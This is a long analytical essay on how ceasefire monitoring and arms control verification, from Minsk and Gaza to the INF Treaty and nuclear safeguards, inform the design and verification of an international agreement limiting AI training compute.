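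Werner and Yuen distinguish outside pressure to make peace from outside help in keeping a peace that the belligerents chose themselves, which tends to work better. Charap and colleagues infer that if a ceasefire depends on outside pressure, the pressure has to last as long as the ceasefire. Later work has not settled whether pressure shortens peace. *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (2019) notes that some researchers find that it does while others find no effect, and proposes separating cases by how costly the pressure was.

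Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter expanded Fortna's 48 ceasefires to 188, covering the years 1914 to 2001, and found that the overall strength of an agreement had no effect on how long peace lasted. However, on-site verification and aerial surveillance did have a statistically significant effect. The overall score may hide the effect of useful provisions by mixing them with useless ones. These two results could also be due to chance, since a researcher who tests ten worthless devices at the usual 5% standard has about a 40% chance of finding at least one that appears to work. But Mattes's result on inspections, from a different set of cases, makes chance somewhat less likely.

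Charap and colleagues do not try to resolve the dispute. They argue that negotiators have to write some provisions, so they may as well choose the ones with the most evidence behind them. This seems right, at least for inspection.

### From ceasefires to AI agreements

Fighting kills people and is immediately visible, so both governments usually know within hours that something has happened, even if they disagree about who started it. Ceasefire observers therefore spend much of their effort establishing responsibility and intent. A secret training run might produce no outward sign for months, so those monitoring AI development would first have to discover that a breach had occurred. We cannot infer from the 0.44 in Clayton and Sticher's data how well they would do this. Even a future dataset of AI agreements would be unreliable, because it would count every undetected breach as a success.

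The incentives also differ. A party that breaks a ceasefire can expect more fighting, but one that breaks a cap on training runs may lose little when the cap collapses. Fortna also observes in Good Authority that ceasefires are most fragile at the start and generally get sturdier with time. A cap on AI could easily weaken over time if better chips and methods made a forbidden run cheaper and quicker each year.

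Several of these devices have fairly close counterparts in an AI agreement, though. A wide demilitarised zone puts time between the decision to attack and the attack. Anything that makes a forbidden training run slow to start, such as keeping surplus chips in storage, would do something similar, but the record of partial zones suggests that partial measures may not be enough. Precise terms should matter at least as much in defining a forbidden run as in drawing a ceasefire line. A joint commission needs no outside power, and it would have plenty of false alarms from data centre monitoring to resolve. Governments could also borrow the phased structure of the Gaza ceasefire, in which each side gives a little at a time and goes further only if the other has cooperated, which limits what either can lose by complying alone.

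Peacekeepers have no obvious counterpart in an agreement between the United States and China, and nobody can force them to sign. Smaller countries, however, could be pressured into signing. If a government joins an AI agreement only because the United States would otherwise cut off its chip supply, Werner and Yuen's argument suggests that it will look for a way to leave as soon as it can get chips elsewhere.

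## What monitors could and could not do in recent ceasefires

In most studies, monitored ceasefires have lasted longer than unmonitored ones, but these averages show little about what the monitors did or why anyone paid attention to them. Monitors in Ukraine, Kosovo and South Sudan all found many violations. The consequences depended largely on whether anyone was ready to act on their reports.

### Eastern Ukraine

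In 2014, fighting began between Ukraine and Russian-backed separatists in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. The Minsk agreements of September 2014 and February 2015 called for a ceasefire and for both sides to pull back their heavy weapons. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 member states include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, already had a Special Monitoring Mission in the country, which began observing the ceasefire. Its monitors were unarmed civilians, and from 2015 it could employ up to 1,000 of them.

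Verjee and Sticher's *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine* reports that the monitoring mission there sometimes counted hundreds or even thousands of violations a day. By the time it stopped work in March 2022, the mission had published almost 2,900 reports. Armed men often turned its patrols back, mostly in separatist areas, and other places were too dangerous to enter, so the mission sent drones. In August 2018, one drone filmed trucks crossing the Russian border at night on a dirt track with no border post. That October, another disappeared while following a convoy near the border.

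The reports were public and went to every OSCE government, but they did not name the side responsible for a violation, even when a reader could work it out. Verjee and Sticher consider this a fundamental weakness. It was understandable, because the OSCE works by consensus and Russia could have closed the mission by refusing to renew its mandate. Without an official finding, Western governments mostly condemned the separatists, while Russia and its allies condemned Ukraine. Governments rarely criticized the side they supported, though such criticism would probably have carried more weight.

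The agreements themselves made matters worse. Charap and colleagues point out that the agreements included no coordinates for the security zone, no procedure for judging disputed incidents and no sanctions for violations. When deadlines passed, the parties kept up the formalities instead of renegotiating.

In the compliance condition, p was close to 1 for heavy shelling near the monitors, but C was close to zero. Naming the culprits might have raised C a little, though Western governments already knew that Russia was involved. Charap and colleagues add that the agreements did not address the security concerns behind Russia's intervention, which left Moscow with little incentive to comply. The mission arranged local pauses in the fighting and helped aid get through. But the monitors could not stop Russia's full invasion in February 2022, and they left after it began.

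### Kosovo and South Sudan

In October 1998, NATO threatened to bomb Yugoslavia over its campaign against Albanian rebels in Kosovo. President Slobodan Milošević then agreed to withdraw some of his forces and admit up to 2,000 unarmed verifiers from the OSCE's Kosovo Verification Mission, while NATO monitored from the air. The rebels had not signed the agreement, and they moved into areas the Yugoslav forces had left. In January 1999, the verifiers found dozens of dead Albanians at the village of Račak. The head of the mission, the American diplomat William Walker, publicly blamed the government's security forces, and Belgrade ordered him out of the country. Peace talks failed, the mission left on 20 March, and NATO began bombing four days later.

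The monitors in Kosovo named a culprit and a powerful outsider acted, but the ceasefire still collapsed. The threat of force had got the monitors into Kosovo, but it also gave Belgrade a reason to see them as scouts for NATO. A government that expects an inspector's report to lead to air strikes will be tempted to obstruct the inspector.

After civil war broke out in South Sudan in December 2013, an East African regional bloc set up three linked monitoring missions, which operated between 2014 and 2023. The monitors often named the side at fault in their reports. But Buchanan, Clayton and Ramsbotham conclude in *Ceasefire monitoring* (2021) that the missions seem to have done little to change the pattern of violence, because even serious violations had no meaningful consequences. The neighbouring governments that received the reports were also not neutral. Uganda had sent troops to fight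 on the South Sudanese government's side.

Buchanan and colleagues, who drew on workshops with more than 200 participants, do not want monitors to punish violators. Monitors who did so would lose their neutrality, on which their safety often depends, and parties that feel policed may become defensive and withdraw. Some participants thought monitoring should concentrate on building trust. Verjee and Sticher, however, want monitors to have explicit authority to name violators publicly. The two positions are compatible if monitors establish who did what and there is someone else to decide on the penalty.

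### When monitoring prompts a violation

Reports can change behaviour even without penalties. For instance, a ceasefire agreement may vaguely require the parties to let aid through, and a report can turn this into a request to remove a particular checkpoint by Friday. The party controlling the checkpoint can then easily show good faith by complying or defiance by refusing, and the monitors must follow up in their next report or look foolish. Because monitors have to choose which incidents to include, each side also has an interest in influencing that choice.

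A party may even break the rules because monitors are present. It might fire a few shots that it knows they will report, as a less risky way to send the enemy a message than a direct attack. It might create incidents in one place to draw monitors away from another. It might test what they can detect and how quickly, perhaps simply to learn whether they would catch its opponent. Or it might commit a small violation to see whether any outside government will punish it. A party might do any of these things without planning to return to war.

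Nobody knows how common such violations are, and a commander's motive for a given shot is hard to establish. But the same logic applies to AI. A state that has just accepted inspections of its data centres would learn a lot from a minor, deniable breach, such as a small error in a declaration. It would learn something about p if inspectors missed the error, and something about C if they found it and nobody objected. Small early breaches therefore deserve a response even when they do no harm, though a prompt demand for a correction can be enough.

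### The ceasefires of 2025 and 2026

The current ceasefire in Gaza began on 10 October 2025, after the phased ceasefire of that January collapsed in March. Laurie Nathan, who helped mediate ceasefire talks in Darfur, examined the October terms in The Global Observatory's *Achieving a Genuine Ceasefire in Gaza* and found little more than an outline. Israeli forces pulled back to a "yellow line" that Israel had drawn alone and whose position was uncertain in places. Israeli forces killed dozens of people who crossed or approached the line.

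By 2 December 2025, the Gaza authorities had counted nearly 600 Israeli violations and at least 356 deaths, while Israel accused Hamas and its allies of at least 18 violations in the first four weeks. No joint commission existed to investigate these allegations, so American officials gave informal rulings. Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that an Israeli drone strike in October was a violation, although the plan suspended aerial bombardment. By contrast, the ceasefire provisions in Sudan's 2005 peace agreement filled more than 15 pages and made a joint commission responsible for disciplining violators.

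More than a year later, the international force the plan promised has yet to enter Gaza. *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says* (Cornwell, 2026) reports that up to 500 personnel will go first to Rafah, which the Israeli army controls. Israel's foreign ministry says their sole mission is to disarm Hamas, but the UN mandate also covers borders, aid and police training. Hamas responded to Israel's approval of the force by calling for a "genuine ceasefire", according to *Hamas calls for 'genuine ceasefire' in Gaza* (AP, 2026). *Hamas Says It’s Committed to US-Backed Disarmament Proposal* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Hamas also reaffirmed its commitment to a US-backed plan to give up its weapons, while accusing Israel of continuing to violate the ceasefire.

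The UN force in Lebanon, UNIFIL, dates from 1978, and since 2006 it has monitored compliance with the Security Council resolution that ended that year's war between Israel and the armed group Hezbollah. Israel calls the mission a failure because Hezbollah built up its weapons anyway. The peacekeepers reply that they helped preserve calm for 17 years, and their commander notes that his mandate was never to disarm Hezbollah. Both sides have a point, since a force can reduce accidental clashes without stopping a deliberate build-up.

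A new war began in March 2026, and Israel and Lebanon reached a truce in April. The truce did not formally include Hezbollah, and Israel used this omission to argue that it could still strike the group (Wise, 2026, *From Iran to Ukraine, lasting ceasefires remain elusive*). In June the two governments agreed that Israel would withdraw in phases as Hezbollah disarmed. By August they had settled on Britain, Italy, Switzerland and Indonesia as possible contributors to a verification mission, according to *UK, Italy among states considered to verify Hezbollah disarmament, sources say* (Cornwell and Gebeily, 2026).

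That agreement has since stalled. Naharnet's *UNIFIL preparing to leave south Lebanon* (2026) reports that UNIFIL's 7,500 peacekeepers will start to leave on 1 January, with no successor agreed. In November, Israel's ambassador to the UN dismissed international forces, saying "We trust only our own soldiers." A government that takes this view will not accept even a competent neutral verifier.

The United States and Iran agreed to a two-week truce on 7 April 2026, after more than a month of war. Neither side published the text, and Wise notes that President Trump did not say who would monitor compliance or what would count as a violation when he announced it. She thinks the truce survived mainly because Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states refused to help with an American naval operation that Iran had threatened to answer with attacks. If so, outsiders with no formal role as guarantors helped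 preserve the truce by withholding support from one party.

In June, Trump signed a broader deal that allowed 60 days to end the war and reach a nuclear accord, according to WTOP News' *The 60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal is expiring* (2026). The two sides soon disagreed about inspections. Vice President JD Vance said that Iran had agreed to let UN nuclear inspectors visit its sites, but Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Says UN Watchdog Will Not Be Allowed to Inspect* (2026) quotes Iran's foreign ministry as saying that no visit to the bombed sites was scheduled. By 27 June, the United States had accused Iran of attacking a cargo ship and struck the country, and Iran had hit back at American sites in the Gulf, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). On 7 December, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described the talks as stalled, with an American naval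 blockade in place and the two sides still exchanging strikes.

Ukraine has no ceasefire to monitor. A three-day pause in May 2026 ended with drone attacks, and Ukraine accused Russia of violating it throughout. Talks in Abu Dhabi in November brought no breakthrough, and *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026) reported that no date had been set for another round.

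Ukraine's European allies have prepared for the problems that made the Minsk agreements fail. Their proposed format for talks includes a working group on ceasefire monitoring, and the EU is developing a "snapback" that would immediately restore sanctions if Russia broke an agreement, according to *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism* (Nowakowsky, 2026). Russia has not accepted the format. The United States has already relaxed some of its restrictions on Russian energy, so Russia may doubt that all its opponents would restore sanctions.

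### Drones, microphones and satellites

The OSCE mission in Ukraine used more remote sensing than any ceasefire mission before it. Monitors used drones to see at night and in places patrols could not reach, fixed cameras to watch known trouble spots, and satellite images to cover wider areas. Acoustic sensors can locate gunfire because sound takes about three seconds to travel a kilometre, so microphones in different places pick up the same shot at different times. With enough microphones, the time differences show roughly where the shot came from. Counter-battery radar tracks a shell in flight and traces its path back to the gun.

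A gun's location can show who fired it if the parties have agreed exactly where the ceasefire line runs. A sensor that places the gun five kilometres east of that line, for example, has more or less identified who fired. If the line is vague, as it was in parts of Gaza, the same measurement may only start another argument.

Charap and colleagues think that a future mission in Ukraine would need such equipment. At the staffing levels of past peacekeeping missions, around 100 people per kilometre, the front line of about 3,300 km would require some 330,000 peacekeepers. The researchers would match the sensors to the terrain, with tethered camera balloons over the northern forests, long-range drones and radar on the open steppe, fixed cameras and microphones in towns, and buoys and uncrewed boats on the water. Russia and Ukraine already have much of this equipment and would learn little new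 from it. Its purpose would be to give a neutral referee its own evidence, so that the referee would not have to rely on what either army chose to share.

A mission like that would collect far more data than people could examine. Charap and colleagues therefore recommend a centre that combines the data and uses AI systems to reduce the number of analysts needed. For example, software might compare two satellite images of the same field and flag fresh vehicle tracks for a person to check. Buchanan and colleagues expect technology to make monitoring faster and safer, but warn of huge volumes of data and new ways for the parties to manipulate it. They also worry that machines will weaken the part of monitoring that builds confidence, since cameras cannot replace a meeting between two officers to discuss an incident.

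The evidence that sensors make parties behave better is thin. Verjee and Sticher conclude from the OSCE mission that stronger monitoring does not necessarily lead to greater compliance. The cameras did not end the fighting, though it might have been worse without them. Verjee and Sticher also found that monitors with good sensors are tempted to record every shot. They would rather use technology to establish the facts of the few violations that matter.

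### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were left in Ukraine, though Moscow kept operational control of them. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine security assurances as it gave up the warheads and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force against it, and to seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons. They also agreed to consult if questions arose about these commitments.

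The memorandum did not oblige the United States or Britain to defend Ukraine or to punish an attacker. American negotiators chose the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a military commitment. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the United States and Britain called for consultations, and Russia declined to take part. The two governments later imposed sanctions and sent Ukraine a great deal of aid, but they did so by choice, and Moscow could not have predicted the size of their response from the memorandum.

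Better monitoring would have changed very little, since everyone could see that Russia had taken Crimea. Ukraine had also given up its nuclear warheads by 1996, as agreed, and could not take them back when Russia broke its promise. A state that gave up its AI chips in return for a similar promise would be in much the same position.

### Failures to look for

Designers can look for several of these failures in the draft of an AI agreement, and unclear rules are the easiest to spot. Minsk and the Gaza plan both left the parties to argue about where a line ran, and a cap on training runs could leave them to argue about which calculations count towards the total. Designers can test for this by giving the draft and some invented incidents to officials from each side separately and checking whether they agree on which incidents are violations.

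Agreements should include a separate rule on blocked access. Charap and colleagues recommend that a ceasefire agreement treat interference with sensors as a violation in itself. Under a similar rule for data centres, the inspecting party could object as soon as a state turned its inspectors away, without having to prove what was happening inside. Because equipment also breaks down by accident, the inspected party should first have a short, fixed time to restore access.

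It is harder to ensure that reports have consequences, because governments like to keep their options open. An agreement can still name who receives a report, set a deadline for their answer, and state what the other side may do if they miss it. Charap and colleagues suggest that repeated non-compliance should automatically trigger renegotiation, which would at least have stopped the parties to Minsk from pretending for years that the agreement was working.

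Better drafting cannot make a guarantor willing to enforce an agreement. Wise observes that the United States and Russia can each veto UN attempts to constrain them, and China has the same power. If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit AI development, the Security Council could not enforce the agreement against either of them. Each would have to rely mainly on steps it could take alone, such as resuming its own training runs, and convince the other in advance that it was prepared to take them.

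## What arms control shows about verification, secrecy and withdrawal

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on several limits to their weapons and kept to most of them for years, although no outsider could enforce a treaty against them either. Many more of their negotiations failed, often because one side would not accept the inspections that the other required. Since then, some agreements have also ended while their inspections were working well.

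### Why inspectors can see too much

Two rivals in an arms race would save a great deal of money if both stopped, but they seldom agree to. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is because the inspections that would prove compliance also make the inspected state less secure. An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. They think fear of secret cheating is an incomplete explanation, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting the other side look.

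In their model, one state can build weapons, and the other can monitor it and respond by attacking or building weapons of its own. For a deal to work, the monitoring must be good enough to deter secret cheating, much as in the compliance condition above, but reveal so little that the inspecting state would still rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned.

Suppose satellites alone would detect 30% of breaches. Each further step of access adds 10 percentage points but gives the inspecting party a military advantage worth 4, and that party will keep the deal as long as its total advantage is no more than 20. The inspected party can then safely allow five steps, which brings detection to 80%. If the gain from cheating equals the loss from the penalty (G = C = 50), detection must reach 50%, so two steps are enough. With G = 500 it must reach 91%, which is more than safe access can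 provide, so no deal is possible. With G = 10 it must reach only 17%, and satellites alone are enough. But if each step gave away an advantage worth 12, only one step would be safe, detection would reach only 40%, and the G = 50 deal would fail. Inspections that expose less can therefore make a deal possible even if they detect no more.

Coe and Vaynman also show that without the trade-off a deal is always possible, however great the temptation to cheat. If monitoring were perfect, a cheater could gain only what it would have gained by arming without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of the weapons in the meantime. This result is more hopeful than the earlier calculation, but it treats arming purely as an expense. A frontier model is also a commercial product, so a state that stops training gives up income as well as a weapon. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that their model leaves out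 costly restrictions on civilian activity.

The monitoring an agreement needs also depends on the size of the permitted arsenal. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons arguably needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few secret weapons would change the balance less. Similarly, one secret training run would matter more under a halt than under a cap that let everyone stay close to the frontier.

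### Palaces, battleships and a missile factory

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but Saddam Hussein went on obstructing UN inspectors, mostly at his palaces and at the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The visits that could have proved Iraq's disarmament would also have shown his enemies how he protected himself. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman believe that if inspections had not carried this risk, Iraq would have accepted them in full and avoided the war. That may be too confident, since the United States was already trying to remove Saddam and might have found another reason to invade.

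Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their large warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count the hulls. Thielmann judges these treaties more harshly, but his criticism concerns tonnage, which spies could not measure well. The British Admiralty thought that only small excesses would escape notice. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, partly because a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low.

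The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can soften the trade-off between verification and secrecy. It banned a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles, many of them on mobile launchers that were hard to track by satellite. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. The two sides settled for permanent inspection of one missile factory each. A sensor at the Soviet factory could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Thirty American inspectors lived beside that factory, in Votkinsk, and watched its gate for thirteen years (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). The United States signed the treaty even though its negotiators knew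 that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

### Where AI chips fall

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley applies to AI, say the severity of the trade-off depends on two properties of a technology. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones. If the uses look alike, inspectors need closer access. The second is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, because close inspection exposes more unrelated secrets when use is widespread.

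Missile silos do well on both counts, since they are conspicuous and serve one purpose. Biotechnology does badly, because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Nuclear plants fall in between. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need to look closely, but they would learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly in the 1970s and 1980s, when both military and civilian use of space technology was spreading. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States could not find an acceptable way to prove that the shuttle was harmless.

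Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the worst group for arms control, with drones and cyber weapons. They suggest regulating how states use it, even though governments could then respond only after the damage was done. Daley places AI compute between missile silos and biotechnology. A large cluster of chips is fairly visible, but it may serve a chatbot, a spy agency and an air force in the same week. Inspectors checking the size of a training run might also learn how fast the country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis, and AI analysis would help them infer this from quite limited records.

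These judgements are compatible because Vaynman and Volpe are mainly concerned with software. A rule about how many chips a state has, and where, is somewhat like a rule about missiles, but a rule about what the chips compute is closer to one about fermenters.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic about chips. Nearly all states have told inspectors where their nuclear energy plants are, and the superpowers told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons, so there is precedent for disclosing the locations of data centres. But Baker's optimism depends on engineers finding a secure way to check chips without exposing the work done on them. It also depends on governments setting up a limited verification system early, so that they can strengthen it quickly later, since each of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew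 out of a weaker one.

### Three inspections or seven

Two sides may disagree about how much inspection is enough even when they know what they want to inspect. Around 1960, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the Western governments wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said three visits a year were enough and any more would be spying, according to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

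According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, Moscow offered three visits in August 1960, compared with the 20 the Americans suggested. The American figure was based on a rule of one visit for every five unidentified tremors. Soviet scientists counted at most 60 such tremors a year, which meant 12 visits, while an American count of 100 would have meant 20. In late 1962, at meetings held without an interpreter, the chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, told his Soviet counterpart that better instruments had reduced the number of visits needed to around eight to ten. Khrushchev then wrote to President Kennedy to accept an "offer" of two to four. Dean (1963) denied ever having made that offer in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*.

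By February 1963, the United States was asking for seven inspection visits, and the Soviet Union was offering two or three. In July, Khrushchev withdrew that offer, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. The treaty the three governments signed in August did not provide for inspections. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground testing legal.

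Four more visits would have made some difference. If one of 60 unidentified tremors was a secret test and inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would find it 5% of the time and seven visits 12%. If five of the 60 were tests, three visits would find at least one 23% of the time and seven visits 47%. Real inspectors would pick the most suspicious tremors and do better. At the 17% threshold for a small gain, three visits would deter a state that needed five secret tests, but seven would not deter a state that needed only one. No seismologist could say how many tests a cheater would need or how much it would gain from them. Dean also noticed that inspectors with two or three visits a year would always have to hold some in reserve, so they could really use only one.

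Daley uses this dispute to illustrate a point from Nancy Gallagher's work on nuclear testing, that "adequate" verification is a political judgement about how much remaining risk to accept. *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990) argues that governments agree on verification when the key players want the agreement and consider the drawbacks tolerable. Players who do not want it exploit the technical difficulties to block it. For instance, a state could in principle muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed conditions that made this easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to do unnoticed. *The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) found that technical arguments again served political ends in the talks of 1982 to 1990, although the talks still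 produced new verification procedures. Allan Krass, writing for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, likewise concluded that governments can settle how much verification is enough only by negotiating over a specific agreement.

Negotiators on AI will probably have the same argument about how small a secret training run monitors must be able to detect. Joint experiments can narrow the disagreement, as those run by a group of seismic experts later did for nuclear tests, but governments will still have to decide which risks to accept.

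### What inspectors caught and missed

The INF inspectors left Votkinsk on schedule in 2001. American intelligence later concluded that Russia had developed a banned cruise missile, and the United States said so publicly in 2014. Russia denied the accusation and kept the missile. The United States had detected the breach but could not get Russia to reverse it, and left the treaty in 2019.

New START ended for other reasons. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The treaty allowed only one extension, which Russia and the United States had used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) notes that no binding transparency rules now cover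 the two countries' strategic nuclear forces.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, closely monitored Iran's reactors and enrichment plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics objected to this gap, but Coe and Vaynman reply that access to the bases could have given the United States targets for a future attack, and that a deal with perfect monitoring might have been impossible. The inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 because he thought its terms were too weak. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

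The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, American officials suspected a weapons plant, but Moscow blamed bad meat, and outsiders could not settle the matter until the early 1990s. Governments later tried to add inspections but failed. Daley attributes this partly to the technology itself and partly to disputes over commercial secrets, export controls and research on biological defences.

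Nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's checks that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, have a mixed record. The original system focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon before the 1991 Gulf War while inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared. That failure persuaded governments to strengthen the system, and many have since accepted rules that make it much easier for inspectors to investigate suspect sites. These investigations often follow a tip from a national intelligence agency.

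Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest version of nuclear safeguards, the strongest US–Russian inspection systems or the sensor network that monitors for nuclear tests. These systems detected every known attempt at a serious violation, but there were only a few such attempts, and a successful one might still be secret. The Iraqi case seems a more useful guide for AI, because a state that wants to break a cap would be foolish to do it at a declared site.

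### What the treaty data add

At a two-day workshop in April 2026, several teams used a database of arms control agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In two-party treaties, the parties themselves supplied the inspectors in 95% of cases. In treaties with more members, an international organisation did so in 47%. The practical reason is that twenty states inspecting one another would need 380 separate arrangements. International organisations also used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

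All ten promises in the data not to interfere with the other side's satellites and similar monitoring equipment come from bilateral treaties, as do all seven bans on hiding things from that equipment. An AI agreement could easily copy these clauses, because they don't require countries to admit inspectors.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues see limits to the comparison between arms control and AI. An AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which is harder than finding a banned chemical. International inspectors earn perhaps $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while the engineers who best understand frontier models may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Governments have tended not to demand special inspections when the suspected country had a powerful ally. The researchers therefore propose that unusual computing patterns trigger inspections automatically.

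Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, used the same database to score the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, according to features such as how much inspectors may see and whether the inspected party can refuse a visit. They chose the weights themselves, so small differences mean little. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average. Eight of the scores look like this beside what happened to the agreements:

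| Agreement | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 59 | Expired in 2009; New START followed |
| New START | 57 | Russia suspended it in 2023; expired in 2026 |
| INF Treaty | 54 | United States left in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 49 | United States left in 2018 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36 | United States left in 2020, Russia in 2021 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 19 | In force, despite the Soviet violation |
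| Antarctic Treaty | 17 | In force |
| Seabed Treaty | 14 | In force |

The well-verified agreements have ended or lost their most important members, while the poorly verified ones have survived. Inspections presumably did not cause this, since governments insist on them where they trust each other least and have most to lose, just as monitors tend to go to ceasefires that are harder to keep. The Seabed Treaty, by contrast, bans nuclear weapons from a place where few governments wanted to put them. Still, the table gives no evidence that good verification makes an agreement last.

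*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 nuclear safeguards tools to see which could transfer to AI, and discusses three in detail. Krawec rates a public database of AI news, research and shipping records as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build one without anyone's consent. The IAEA already has such a system for nuclear matters, which collects new items twice a day for analysts to check. Voluntary reporting by AI companies gets a medium rating, since they already publish some safety information about their models. Compulsory lists of all the hardware in a data centre get a low rating, because no existing authority could demand them.

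On this scale, the tools that are easiest to introduce also bind governments least. But Krawec is rating what could be done now. A treaty capping training runs could also create the missing authority, which would make hardware lists one of the more practical measures. The IAEA compares what states declare with what inspectors find and what open sources suggest. This method should also transfer well to AI, since a cheater would have to keep all three consistent.

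### Leaving openly

In a Carnegie Endowment (2010) debate on abolishing nuclear weapons, contributors argued that even perfect verification would leave the problem of how to respond to a state that chose to break the ban. A state can do so openly, and in Coe and Vaynman's model the inspected party can shut out the inspectors and then begin to arm. It gives up secrecy and can expect an immediate response, but the other side can no longer use the inspections to prepare an attack. Detection is then certain (p = 1 in the notation used earlier), so a state benefits from leaving whenever the gain exceeds the harm from the others' response. Better monitoring cannot raise p further, and it may even lead a determined state to leave because cheating in secret has become hopeless.

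In 1958 the nuclear powers stopped testing while they negotiated a treaty, and the pause lasted nearly three years, as CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts. American officials worried that the Soviet Union was testing in secret, but on 30 August 1961 Moscow openly announced that it was resuming. By 5 September it had carried out three tests, so it must have been preparing for some time. North Korea did something similar over a longer period. Inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium declarations in 1992. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

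Governments usually insist on a right to withdraw. In 1963 the United States gave up an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions to get Soviet agreement to a withdrawal clause. Such clauses often require a few months' notice, which helps only if the departing state keeps to the limits during that period. A state that broke them could finish a six-week training run well before a three-month notice period ended.

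Domestic politics can end a working agreement, as it did when a new American president left the Iran deal. But the uncertainty created by a change of leader may also make rivals more willing to agree, according to the summary of Vaynman's latest book in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

However, physical limits can still constrain a state after an agreement ends. The Iran deal required Iran to dismantle or store about two-thirds of its centrifuges and give up most of its enriched uranium. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. When the deal collapsed, Iran had to rebuild before it could pose the same threat. A state that has only agreed not to use its AI chips for a prohibited purpose could start doing so the day it leaves the agreement.

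## Choosing a rule that can be checked, and counting the chips it covers

If two governments simply agreed not to build dangerous AI, inspectors could not catch a violation in time, because nobody can reliably tell what a model will be able to do before it is trained. People who design agreements therefore look for something that inspectors can measure and that roughly tracks the danger. Many have settled on the compute used in a training run, and their plans for checking it usually start by counting AI chips.

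### From a goal to a claim

Governments could argue about nearly every word of the rule "no undeclared training run above a set amount of compute". They could dispute whether further training of a finished model is a new run, and whether calculations with less precise numbers, which chips can do faster, count in full. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that covers both cases. Under the draft, any process that adjusts a model's numbers is a training run, and less precise calculations count in full. The draft also presumes that an unauthorised run above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to prove intent.

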